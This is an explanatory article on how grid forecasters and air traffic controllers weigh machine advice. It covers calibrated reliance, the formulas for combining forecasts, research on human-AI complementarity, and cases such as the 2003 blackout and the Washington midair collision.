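# Combining human judgement with machine advice in grid forecasting and air traffic control

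## Operators, machine advice and the two ways to misjudge it

Grid forecasters predict how much electricity people will use over the coming hours and days. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart while directing them to their destinations. In both fields, computers now do much of the calculation. They predict demand and flight paths, warn of problems and, in some places, propose solutions. A human operator usually still makes the decision, and can err by following wrong advice or by overriding correct advice.

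### Four jobs

PJM runs the high-voltage grid for more than 67 million people in 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Each day, its operators forecast how much power the region will need in each hour of the next day. They start with the calendar and the weather, because demand on a cold Tuesday is very different from demand on a mild Sunday. They then consult models. PJM's *Daily Load Forecasts Show Larger Grid Picture*, an older account with an example from July 2016, describes eight of them, many of which were neural networks (statistical models that learn patterns from past data). One was used for average days and others for sudden changes in the weather or extreme temperatures. Another tool lists past days that resemble the next day and lets the operator choose among them, and it often performs best on holidays. The operator plots and compares the models' results, then raises or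 lowers the load forecast, the prediction of demand that PJM publishes. Training slides from PJM (2020) also describe operators modifying the current and next-day forecasts based on experience and judgement.

PJM aims to forecast electricity use to within 3 percent of the actual figure, according to its *Load Forecasting*. At a summer peak of about 154,000 megawatts, 3 percent is about 4,600 megawatts, the output of four to five large nuclear reactors. A forecast that is too high keeps unneeded power plants on standby, while one that is too low can leave the grid without enough reserve in an emergency.

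Control-room operators must keep electricity supply matched to demand at every moment, though the day never quite matches the forecast. They judge the balance by the grid's frequency, which in North America should stay at 60 hertz and falls when demand exceeds generation. According to PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026), operators on an ordinary shift direct power producers to raise or lower output, watch the transmission lines for overloads and keep analysing what could go wrong.

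The grid must also keep working after the sudden loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator. Engineers call this condition N−1, where N is the full set of elements. Suppose two parallel lines carry 600 megawatts each and can each bear 1,000. If one fails, the other may have to carry 1,200, so the operator has to act while both lines are still within their limits. The options include switching connections, shifting generation between plants, limiting consumption and using batteries. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues report in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* that grid engineers mostly search for the right remedy by hand and check it in simulation, with little help from automated assistants.

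In *A Day in the Life of a System Operator*, Billo describes one such day at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, where he directed operations planning. The day-ahead forecast for 20 June 2023 put demand at 82,400 megawatts. At 4:30 p.m., near the peak, demand was 79,226 megawatts, about 4 percent lower. Temperatures were slightly below forecast, and large consumers had cut their use because prices were close to the market's cap. ERCOT's operational forecasts did not yet account for that response to prices. Wind power was also below forecast, by nearly 1,800 megawatts at 4:30 and by more than 2,000 an hour later, as solar output was falling. The operators covered the missing wind with reserves that ERCOT had bought in advance for such days.

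Lorraine Taylor is an air traffic controller at the Swanwick control centre in southern England, run by the air navigation company NATS. She told Samantha Mayling of *Travel Weekly* that she begins a shift by reading new notices and checking the winds, any bad weather and the traffic prediction for her sector, the block of airspace she will control. She may work as tactical controller, responsible for the aircraft inside the sector, or as planner, who agrees the levels at which aircraft enter and leave it, deals with other units by phone and listens to the radio for errors.

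As a basic rule, area controllers, who handle aircraft en route between airports, must keep them either 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (NATS, 2015). The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 5. Radar Separation* also sets 5 miles for en-route traffic below 60,000 feet, but allows 3 miles up to 23,000 feet under specified conditions. Two aircraft flying head-on at 500 knots each close a gap of 5 nautical miles in 18 seconds, so a controller needs to find a conflict, meaning a predicted loss of the required distance, some minutes before it happens. At Swanwick, a tool called iFACTS helps by projecting each flight up to 18 minutes ahead.

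A controller can handle only so many aircraft at once, so flow managers plan routes and departure times to keep traffic within the capacity of each airport and block of airspace. In Europe, the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL coordinates this work across a network of about 1,750 sectors, which carried 10.7 million flights in 2024. The *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) sets out procedures for air traffic flow and capacity management (ATFCM), starting with a draft plan two days ahead, followed by a plan the day before and adjustments on the day. During a shift, the flow manager watches the predicted load on each sector. An older FlightGlobal article describes a desk of this kind at Swanwick, where computers analysed flight plans for several hours ahead to find likely overloads. The remedies in *A Guide to the Network Manager Operations Centre* include rerouting flights, capping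 their altitude, changing how a centre divides its airspace and imposing a regulation, which holds flights on the ground until the sector has room.

### Forecasts, alerts and advisories

Operators receive machine advice in three forms. A forecast predicts future conditions, and the operator decides whether they are a problem. An alert warns that something may be wrong but doesn't propose a remedy. An advisory recommends a specific action.

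Forecasts generally leave the most time for checking. Tomorrow's load forecast can be revised several times before it is used, and the forecaster can compare models, look up past days and wait for newer weather data. Shorter-range forecasts leave less time. PJM also produces a five-minute load forecast that covers only the next six hours and goes into the software that selects which power plants to run. A controller using iFACTS has 18 minutes at most.

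An alert may leave a controller almost no time to decide. Controllers' radar systems include a short-term conflict alert, which *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes as the last line of defence in the air traffic management system. When an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the controller's conflict alert had sounded about 20 seconds earlier, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. Nobody can weigh the evidence for and against an alert in 20 seconds, so the controller has to rely on a habit or a rule already in place.

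For an advisory the time depends on the action. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still work:

last time to decide = deadline − lead time of the action

If an overloaded line will disconnect automatically at 14:30 and a power plant needs 20 minutes to change its output, the operator must decide by 14:10. An advisory that appears at 14:05 leaves five minutes to check it. In air traffic, the same group distinguish decisions made up to one or two hours ahead, such as splitting a sector before a planned military exercise, from those that must be made within minutes because of a sudden staff shortage or emergency. Supervisors now make these decisions without an integrated support tool. The AI system the group describe would recommend sector plans or, at higher levels of automation, implement them itself.

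### What counts as relying well

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together perform better than either would alone. If a model's average error is 3 percent and a forecaster's is 4, a joint error of 3.5 percent improves on the forecaster but is not complementarity, because PJM or any other grid operator would do better to publish the model's forecast unchanged. Whether a pair can achieve complementarity depends largely on whether they err on different cases.

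Within a single decision there are four possible outcomes.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator follows it** | Correct reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The operator overrides it** | Under-reliance | Correct override |

Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) give much the same definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of research on AI advice, and warn against judging people by how often they agree with the machine. Suppose a tool chooses between two options and is right 90 times in 100, and two operators each follow it 90 times and override it ten times. The operator who overrides it only when it is wrong gets all 100 right, while the one who overrides it only when it is right gets 80.

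A third operator who always obeyed would have got 90 right. In a two-way choice where all mistakes are equally serious, overriding improves results only if more than half of the overrides fall on wrong advice. Here only a tenth of the advice is wrong, so the operator has to pick out cases in which the tool errs at least five times as often as usual. Some operators may have information that lets them do this, such as news of a factory closure that the load model lacks. Operators without such information get better results by always obeying, although Raees and Papangelis would call that mere compliance, not appropriate reliance.

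It is harder to call a load forecast right or wrong, because every forecast has some error. One test is whether the error falls within a set band, such as PJM's 3 percent. Another is whether the forecaster's change brought the forecast closer to actual demand.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these two errors misuse and disuse, in a classification of how people deal with automation that also included use and abuse. Misuse meant over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. Disuse meant neglecting or underusing automation. They said a common cause was false alarms, which often occur because designers set the threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Abuse meant designers and managers automating a task without regard for the effect on the people who do the remaining work. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can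 itself promote misuse and disuse, so designers and managers may share the blame when an operator makes a mistake such as switching off a badly tuned alarm.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, examined what causes misuse and disuse. In one example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See argued that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not, so the aim should be trust that matches what the automation can do. Calibrated reliance applies the same idea to behaviour, with people relying on automation to the extent that its capabilities justify.

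### Trust and reliance

Trust in automation is an attitude, and it does not always lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often circumstances get in the way, as when an operator trusts a tool but has no time to engage it, or finds that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they trust little. High trust scores on a questionnaire therefore do not show that controllers follow the right advisories.

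Lee and See distinguish three aspects of how well trust fits the machine. Calibration is the match between the level of trust and the machine's capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole. A forecaster who trusts the everyday neural network as much on Thanksgiving as on an ordinary Thursday may have the right level of trust on average but trust it too much on the holiday.

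People can base trust on the machine's record (performance), on how it works (process) or on what its designers built it to do (purpose). Lee and See argue that trust based on several of these is stronger than trust based on one. They also think that showing operators all three kinds of information could make their trust more appropriate, if the information is presented in a way that suits how people form trust.

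### How both errors cause harm

The utility FirstEnergy made a version of each error in the blackout of 14 August 2003. A control-room alarm was not working, and the operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees. They took no action that might have contained the outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. This is over-reliance only in a loose sense, because the machine gave no advice. But a silent alarm normally means that nothing is wrong, and anyone who read it that way was misinformed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* found that FirstEnergy also did not use an effective contingency analysis capability, software that tests whether the grid could survive a further loss. That is closer to disuse, because the company went without a tool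 that could have produced a correct warning, although nobody rejected a particular one. The blackout spread across eight US states and Ontario and cost $6 billion or more by some estimates.

An air traffic controller who relies on the conflict alert to catch every conflict is unprotected when it misses one, and *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* treats such misses as potentially hazardous. The Washington collision, which killed all 67 people on the two aircraft, partly illustrates the opposite danger of giving an alert too little weight. It involved an airport tower rather than en-route control, and the controller did respond to the alert. Less than two seconds after it sounded, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the airliner in sight, and he then told them to pass behind it. He accepted their reply that they had the aircraft in sight and did not issue a safety alert, which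 would have given the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend. Homendy's analysis concludes that a standard safety alert could have let either crew avert the collision.

The controller acted on a correct alert, but too weakly. He was working two positions at once and had 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the impact. Relying on pilots' word had kept helicopters and airliners apart many times before, and the alert gave him little reason to treat this occasion differently. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the presentation of the NTSB's human performance findings, Wilson (2026) noted that conflict alerts were common at the airport, that controllers might have become desensitised to them, and that an alert looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was.

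## When a human and a machine together beat either alone

A person can improve on a machine's output only if the two make different mistakes. Errors in load forecasts have a size and a direction, so combining the person's forecast with the machine's helps when their errors partly cancel. Errors in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two aircraft are in conflict, can't partly cancel, so the gain depends on the operator overriding the machine in the right cases.

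### Combining two forecasts

Suppose a forecaster and a model each predict tomorrow's peak demand without seeing the other's figure, and the grid company publishes a weighted average:

joint forecast = w × human forecast + (1 − w) × machine forecast

At w = 0.25, the company takes the machine's figure and moves it a quarter of the way towards the human's.

Let h and m be the typical errors of the human and the machine. "Typical" here means the root mean square: square each day's error, average the squares and take the square root. Let r be the error correlation, which is 1 when the two errors rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation and −1 when they move in exactly opposite directions. If neither forecast runs consistently high or low, the joint forecast has an average squared error of

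w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·m

The first two terms come from each party's own errors, and the third from the errors they share. The third term shrinks as r falls and turns negative when the errors tend to offset each other. The average squared error is lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

2wh² − 2(1 − w)m² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·h·m = 0

Solving for w gives the best weight on the human forecast:

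w = (m² − r·h·m) / (h² + m² − 2r·h·m)

Bates and Granger introduced weights of this kind in 1969. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the research that followed, gives the version for any number of forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster has a typical error of 500 megawatts and a model has one of 400. At r = 0.5, the top of the fraction is 160,000 − 100,000 = 60,000 and the bottom is 410,000 − 200,000 = 210,000, so the best weight on the human is 0.29. The joint error is about 378 megawatts, which is 22 megawatts lower than the model's error alone, even though the forecaster is less accurate than the model.

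| Error correlation | Best weight on the human | Error at the best weight | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 312 MW | 320 MW |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 378 MW | 391 MW |
| 0.8 | 0 | 400 MW | 427 MW |

At r = 0.8 the top of the fraction is zero, so the forecaster adds nothing and a plain average is worse than the model alone. In general, the weaker forecaster should get a positive weight only if r is below m/h, the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which is 0.8 here. If engineers cut the model's typical error to 300 megawatts, the limit would fall to 0.6, and a forecaster who had been useful at r = 0.7 would no longer be.

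Above the limit, the best weight on the human's forecast is negative. At r = 0.9 it is −0.4, which means moving the published figure from the model's forecast away from the human's. This helps because the forecaster tends to err in the same direction as the model but by more, so the gap between their forecasts gives some indication of which way the model is wrong. In theory this reduces the error to 390 megawatts, but only a very reliable estimate of r would justify using a negative weight.

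Bates and Granger themselves warned that forecasters can estimate correlations poorly in practice. In the comparisons that *Forecast combinations* reviews, weights that ignored correlations did better than weights that used them. Economists have also repeatedly found that simple combinations outperform sophisticated ones. They call this the "forecast combination puzzle", which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) traces to Stock and Watson (2004).

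Ignoring the correlation adds little error only when the correlation is moderate. In the example, treating r as zero gives the human forecast a weight of 0.39. If the true correlation is 0.5, the combined forecast has an error of 381 megawatts, only 3 more than the best possible. If it is 0.8, the error is 417 megawatts, which is larger than the model's error alone. PJM's forecasters study the model's output before settling on a figure, so they probably share many of its errors. A plain average of the human and machine forecasts would therefore be a risky default for them.

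The formula also treats forecasts that are 1,000 megawatts too high and 1,000 megawatts too low as equally bad. The review cites work by Elliott and Timmermann showing that the best weights depend strongly on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. A grid company that fears shortages more than idle plants may therefore want a different weight from the one that minimises squared error.

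### Yes-or-no decisions

When a machine chooses between two answers, the operator must either accept its choice or replace it. The pair therefore beats the machine alone only if the operator's overrides correct more errors than they introduce.

Suppose a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the operator catches 60 of its 100 errors. If the operator also wrongly overrides 5 percent of the correct advice, that loses 45 cases, and the pair gets 900 + 60 − 45 = 915 right. At 8 percent the loss is 72 cases and the pair gets 888, fewer than the machine alone. The break-even rate is 60/900, or 6.7 percent. More generally, overriding helps when

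share of correct advice wrongly overridden < share of errors caught × (1 − a) / a

where a is the machine's accuracy.

If the machine is 99 percent accurate over 1,000 cases and the operator still catches 60 percent of its errors, the operator corrects six of the ten errors. The other 990 pieces of advice are correct, so the break-even rate for wrongly overriding them falls to 6/990, or 0.6 percent. An operator who still wrongly overrode 5 percent would lose about 50 cases to gain six, leaving the pair with 946 correct. The operator is as good at spotting errors as before, but because the machine has improved, the pair now does worse than the machine alone.

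Complementarity means that the operator and the machine together beat both the machine alone and the operator alone. An operator who overrides the machine at every disagreement ends up with the answers he or she would have given alone. To beat both, the operator must override the machine in some disagreements and give way in others, mostly those in which the machine is right.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turned this into exact conditions. Suppose that the operator above would have been right in 880 cases alone, and that the 160 disagreements with the machine end like this:

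| | Operator right, machine wrong | Machine right, operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Final decision follows the operator** | 60 | 45 |
| **Final decision follows the machine** | 10 | 45 |

"Human correction" holds when the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision follows the human over the machine. Here it is wrong in 60 of 105. "Algorithmic correction" holds when the human is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision follows the machine over the human, and here the operator is wrong in 45 of 55. The pair therefore gets 60 − 45 = 15 more cases right than the machine and 45 − 10 = 35 more than the operator. Campagner and colleagues proved that, if the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree, complementarity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the machine is more accurate than the human, human correction alone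 is enough, because a pair that beats the machine also beats the human.

They then looked at seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then made a final decision. Five of the seven used simulated AI systems. The last two columns count only cases in which the clinician and the machine had disagreed.

| Study | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Together | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides |
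|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

Clinicians and the machine together beat either alone in three studies, and in all three the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the machine. In the other four studies the machine was better than the clinicians, and the pair performed better than the clinicians but worse than the machine. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine can keep the pair from beating both members because people stop making the corrections that would justify their presence.

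Their counts support the pattern better than the explanation. In the four studies where the machine was better, clinicians who were wrong when the machine was right kept their wrong answer 1,339 times out of 2,016. Clinicians who were right when the machine was wrong gave up their answer only 169 times out of 1,188. These pairs failed mainly because clinicians relied too little on the machine, not because a strong machine had made them too ready to defer. Clinicians committed to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which may have anchored them to their first answer. The studies were not a controlled test, as Campagner and colleagues acknowledge. Tasks, staff and machines differed between studies, so the data cannot isolate the effect of the machine's accuracy.

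### Where different errors come from

A person and a machine may get different cases wrong because they have different information or because they process the same information differently. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) call these information asymmetry and capability asymmetry in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, and they tested each in an online experiment.

In the first experiment, participants estimated the prices of 15 houses with a model's help. The model used the address, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and its average error on these houses was $163,080. For each house, participants gave their own estimate, saw the model's and then gave a final one. One group also saw a photograph of the house, which the model did not have.

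| | Human alone | Human with the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the photograph** | $251,282 | $160,095 |
| **With the photograph** | $200,510 | $148,009 |

Without the photograph, the small gain over the model could have been due to chance. With it, the pair clearly beat the model, even though the participants' own estimates were still much worse than the model's. Participants also made better use of what they knew when they had the photograph. Hemmer and colleagues calculated how much the error would have fallen if every final figure had matched the more accurate of the participant's and the model's estimates. Participants achieved 34 percent of that reduction without the photograph and 45 percent with it.

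A load forecaster who knows that a factory will close tomorrow has information the model lacks, as did the participants with the photograph. The advantage lasts only until someone gives the model that information. ERCOT's forecasts, for example, did not yet account for large consumers cutting their use when prices were high. Once they do, an operator who still adjusts for this effect will count it twice.

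In the second experiment, people and machines classified the same distorted images. Hemmer and colleagues trained one model in the usual way and a second, complementary model with human answers as additional labels, to make it better at classifying the images that people find hard. On the 15 images in the experiment, both models had an error rate of 26.7 percent, and people alone had an error rate of about 30 percent. People's error rate was 24.7 percent when they worked with the ordinary model and 14.6 percent when they worked with the complementary one.

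The two models were equally accurate on those images only because the researchers had selected the images to make them so. Across the full test set, the complementary model had an error rate of 33.8 percent, against 26.7 percent for the other. A company that chose models by accuracy alone would therefore have rejected the one that gave better results when paired with a person, though that would be the right choice if the machine were to work alone.

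Making different errors is not enough for a human and a machine to do better together if one of them is better on every kind of case. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divided cases into kinds, such as easy and hard images, and assumed that the pair's loss (a general measure of error) on each kind lies between the human's and the machine's. Under that assumption, the pair cannot beat both the human alone and the machine alone if either is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the human has the same influence on every kind.

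This seems to contradict the forecasting formula, in which combining human and machine forecasts with a fixed weight of 0.29 beat either alone. But the formula averages forecasts, while Donahue and colleagues average losses. If a forecaster is 300 megawatts too high and a machine is 300 too low, the average of their forecasts is exactly right, but the average of their losses is still 300. Donahue and colleagues' model therefore leaves out any cancelling of errors within a single case, so it describes yes-or-no decisions well but averaged load forecasts poorly.

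One comparison involves two situations in which the human's average loss is 0.75 and the machine's is 0.50. In both, two kinds of case are equally common, and the human has a weight of 0.25 on the first kind and 0.75 on the second.

| | Human | Machine | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small differences: first kind** | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| **Small differences: second kind** | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
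| **Small differences: average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Large differences: first kind** | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| **Large differences: second kind** | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| **Large differences: average** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The human relies on the machine in the right places in both situations, but only the large differences make the pair better than either alone. The human and the machine need not be weak on opposite kinds of cases. In another example from Donahue and colleagues, both do worse on the first kind, but the pair still reaches 0.45 because the human is almost perfect on the second.

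A pair that achieves complementarity can also do worse than the human alone on some kinds of case. In the lower half of the table, the human alone has a loss of 0.35 on the second kind, and the pair has a loss of 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that a pair cannot achieve complementarity and also improve on the human alone for every kind of case. If the second kind were public holidays, on which an experienced forecaster beats the model, consulting the model all year could lower the yearly error while making the holiday forecasts worse. A grid company that tracked only the yearly error would not notice the worse holiday forecasts.

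### Why no simple rule guarantees a gain

When a human and a machine disagree, following the more confident one can give worse results than relying on the less accurate one alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, showed that this can happen even when both are calibrated, meaning that events to which each gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. The same is true, in some situations, of any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, including averaging them or taking a majority vote, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party.

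Suppose a controller judges 1,000 pairs of aircraft to be safe with 95 percent confidence, and 50 of them are in fact in conflict, so the controller is perfectly calibrated. All 50 conflicts might still be among 60 pairs for which the machine gives a 60 percent chance of conflict. A rule that follows the more confident party sides with the controller on those 60 pairs and is wrong on 50 of them. The controller's 95 percent confidence is accurate across all 1,000 pairs but far too high for those 60, of which only 10 are safe.

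The theorem shows that good self-knowledge on both sides does not guarantee a good result, not that pairs usually do badly. Peng and colleagues say a combination can work if the two parties make independent errors or if there is data on how they have performed together. A log of past disagreements that records who turned out to be right would supply that data. They add that, even without either condition, following a calibrated party is always safe when it is completely certain. A company can therefore give one party the main responsibility and let the other step in only for obvious mistakes.

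Campagner and colleagues take a different approach, in which operators can look at the particular case rather than apply a fixed rule to two numbers. For example, a forecaster who overrides a model because a storm has cut power to a city is using more than a confidence level.

Operators may also be unsure how good the machine is, such as after a software update or in unfamiliar weather. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when a decision-maker in this position can use the machine's forecast and be sure of doing better than without it. They assume the decision-maker knows how the human's forecasts relate to the truth and to the machine's forecasts, but not how closely the machine's forecasts track the truth.

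If the person knew that too, any new information in the machine's forecast would help. Without it, the errors matter more. When the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or tend to offset, and the machine has at least some minimum relation to the truth, a safe rule exists. The person starts from the human forecast and adds a small multiple of whatever in the machine's forecast the human's did not already predict. When the errors are positively correlated, the rule works only if

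shared error < minimum information in the machine's forecast × share of noise in the human's

Shared error and information are both covariances, which measure how far two quantities vary together. Noise is the part of the variation in the human's forecasts that does not reflect the truth. The better the human forecaster, the lower the shared error must be. If the minimum information is 0.5, the shared error must be below 0.2 when noise makes up 40 percent of the variation in the human's forecasts, and below 0.05 for an expert whose forecasts are only 10 percent noise.

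Byun and Wilder then measured how closely the errors of two language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, correlated with people's errors. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, the correlation was 0.96. On predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments, it was 0.22. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the survey experiments, the only negative correlation from any of their prompts. Even in that case, adding the model reduced the human's average squared error by only about 6 percent, after correction for the human's systematic errors.

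These results compare the pair with the human alone, which is an easier test than complementarity. They may also have little bearing on load models, because a language model learns largely from what people have written and may pick up their mistakes, whereas a load model learns from past demand and weather.

### Complementarity as a standard

A human-machine pair can achieve complementarity and still be a poor choice. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) make four criticisms of using complementarity as the standard for good collaboration.

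They argue that complementarity lacks a firm theoretical basis. In their view, the two asymmetries that Hemmer and colleagues describe explain why people and machines differ but not how a person reconciles two conflicting answers. Complementarity can also be measured only once the correct answers are known, so a controller deciding whether to turn an aircraft cannot check whether the partnership is working in that case.

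Their other two criticisms concern what the measure leaves out. It is purely relative, so an unskilled person and an inaccurate machine can achieve complementarity by being slightly less bad together, and it takes no account of fairness, workload or how performance holds up in new conditions. Nor does it consider the size of the gain or what the gain costs. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost:

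net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost of the human's involvement

Here λ is the reduction in error that an organisation demands for each unit of cost. In the load forecasting example, the forecaster and the model together improved on the model alone by 22 megawatts. If the grid company demands 5 megawatts for each hour of a forecaster's time, the forecaster is worth consulting for up to 4.4 hours a day. The organisation must set λ by judging how much accuracy is worth, since no formula can determine it.

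Ferrario and colleagues would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside validation, training and monitoring. They advise regulators not to require complementarity, because no pair can beat a machine that never errs, yet a person who always defers to such a machine is following an entirely reliable procedure.

### The case for removing the human

The argument for full automation holds if the machine is much better than the operator, even if it is imperfect. When a machine is 99 percent accurate, an operator who catches 60 percent of its errors still makes the results worse by wrongly overriding one correct answer in 100. Few people keep their wrong overrides below that rate. In all four clinical studies where the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, letting its answers stand would have produced better results than letting clinicians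 revise them. In the endoscopy study on bleeding, the gain would have been five percentage points. Asking operators to be careful does not solve the problem, because they have no reliable signal of when to step in. Human review also takes time and money, and its benefit shrinks as machines improve. A forecaster with a typical error of 500 megawatts can improve the forecasts of a model with a typical error of 100 megawatts only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.2.

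This argument is hard to answer for routine cases. But there are two objections to removing people altogether, one about rare cases and one about the harm different mistakes cause.

A machine with high average accuracy can still do poorly on a small group of cases. Suppose that it gets 985 of 990 ordinary cases right but only five of ten unusual ones, for an overall accuracy of 99 percent. An operator who leaves the ordinary cases to the machine, decides all the unusual ones and gets eight of them right raises the total from 990 to 993. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such exceptions "broken leg" cases, after the example of a formula that reliably predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema until he breaks his leg. A person who knows about the broken leg should override the formula.

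This reply defends a much narrower role for the operator than checking everything. The operator must recognise the unusual cases and judge them better than the machine does. Someone who thinks every tenth case is unusual will do more harm than good. The exception that Peng and colleagues allow suggests the same division of work, in which the machine decides and the person steps in only for obvious errors. This arrangement guarantees an improvement only if people are right when they feel certain.

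More frequent overrides can be justified when a missed machine error does more harm than a wrong override. In the earlier example, the machine is 99 percent accurate and the operator corrects six errors while introducing about 50. That operator does more harm than good if all mistakes are equally serious, but is worth keeping if an uncorrected machine error is more than about eight times as harmful as a wrong override. In air traffic control the ratio could be far higher, since a needless turn wastes some fuel and a few minutes while a missed conflict can kill people. The same trade-off affects where designers set the threshold for an alert.

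A wrong override does little harm only when the operator's alternative is safe. If the machine's advice to climb is correct and the pilot descends instead, the override may cause a collision. A wrong override then does as much harm as an uncorrected machine error, and the break-even rate returns to 0.6 percent. In such cases, a fixed rule to follow the machine's advice is safer than case-by-case judgement unless operators are extremely selective about when they override it.

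Campagner and colleagues suggest that a machine could withhold its advice when the risk of a broken-leg case is high, leaving the operator to decide without it. The operator would then not have to spot every exception, only those the machine was not designed to detect. For example, a forecasting model can flag a temperature outside the range of its training data, but the operator would still have to notice a factory closure that nobody had entered into the model.

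## How people weigh machine advice in experiments

A forecaster who revises a model's figure by eye gives the model some weight without calculating it. Psychologists measure how much weight people give to advice by comparing their answers before and after they see it. Most participants in these experiments are members of the public.

### Measuring reliance

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is how far a person moves towards the advice:

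weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A forecaster who first expects 10,000 megawatts, sees a model's forecast of 10,400 and settles on 10,100 has given the model a weight of 25 percent. Whether that is too little depends on how accurate the forecaster and the model are. If they are equally accurate and neither is consistently too high or too low, the best fixed weight is 50 percent. The right weight is harder to find in most situations, and *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015) describes researchers' understanding of it as limited. The measure also becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the model had forecast 10,010 and the forecaster had settled on 10,030, the weight would have been 300 percent.

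People giving yes-or-no answers can't move part of the way towards the machine's answer, so researchers count how often they agree with it or switch to it. Suppose three operators each judge the same 100 cases. All three give the same initial answers, which are right in 72 cases, while the machine's answers are right in 80. The operators disagree with the machine in 40 cases, of which the machine is right in 24 and the operators in 16. Each operator then switches to the machine's answer in 20 of those 40 cases.

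| | Final agreement with the machine | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selective operator** | 80% | 20 of 24 | 16 of 16 | 92 |
| **Operator who switches at random** | 80% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 16 | 76 |
| **Operator who switches in the wrong cases** | 80% | 4 of 24 | 0 of 16 | 60 |

All three operators have the same agreement and switching rates, but only the selective operator outperforms the machine. The reason is in the two middle columns, which give the rates that Raees and Papangelis call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They found these rates in about ten of the 22 studies they reviewed. Both rates cover only cases in which the person and the machine at first disagreed and one of them was right.

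An older method counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. By that method, the selective operator over-relied on four of the machine's 20 wrong answers, even though the operator had already made the same mistakes without the advice. Researchers also measure over-reliance more often than under-reliance (13 of the 22 studies, compared with eight), so a count of published findings would make over-reliance look more common than it is.

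### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). Each experiment reported the performance of people alone, the machine alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

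On average, people with a machine did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combinations therefore did not achieve complementarity.

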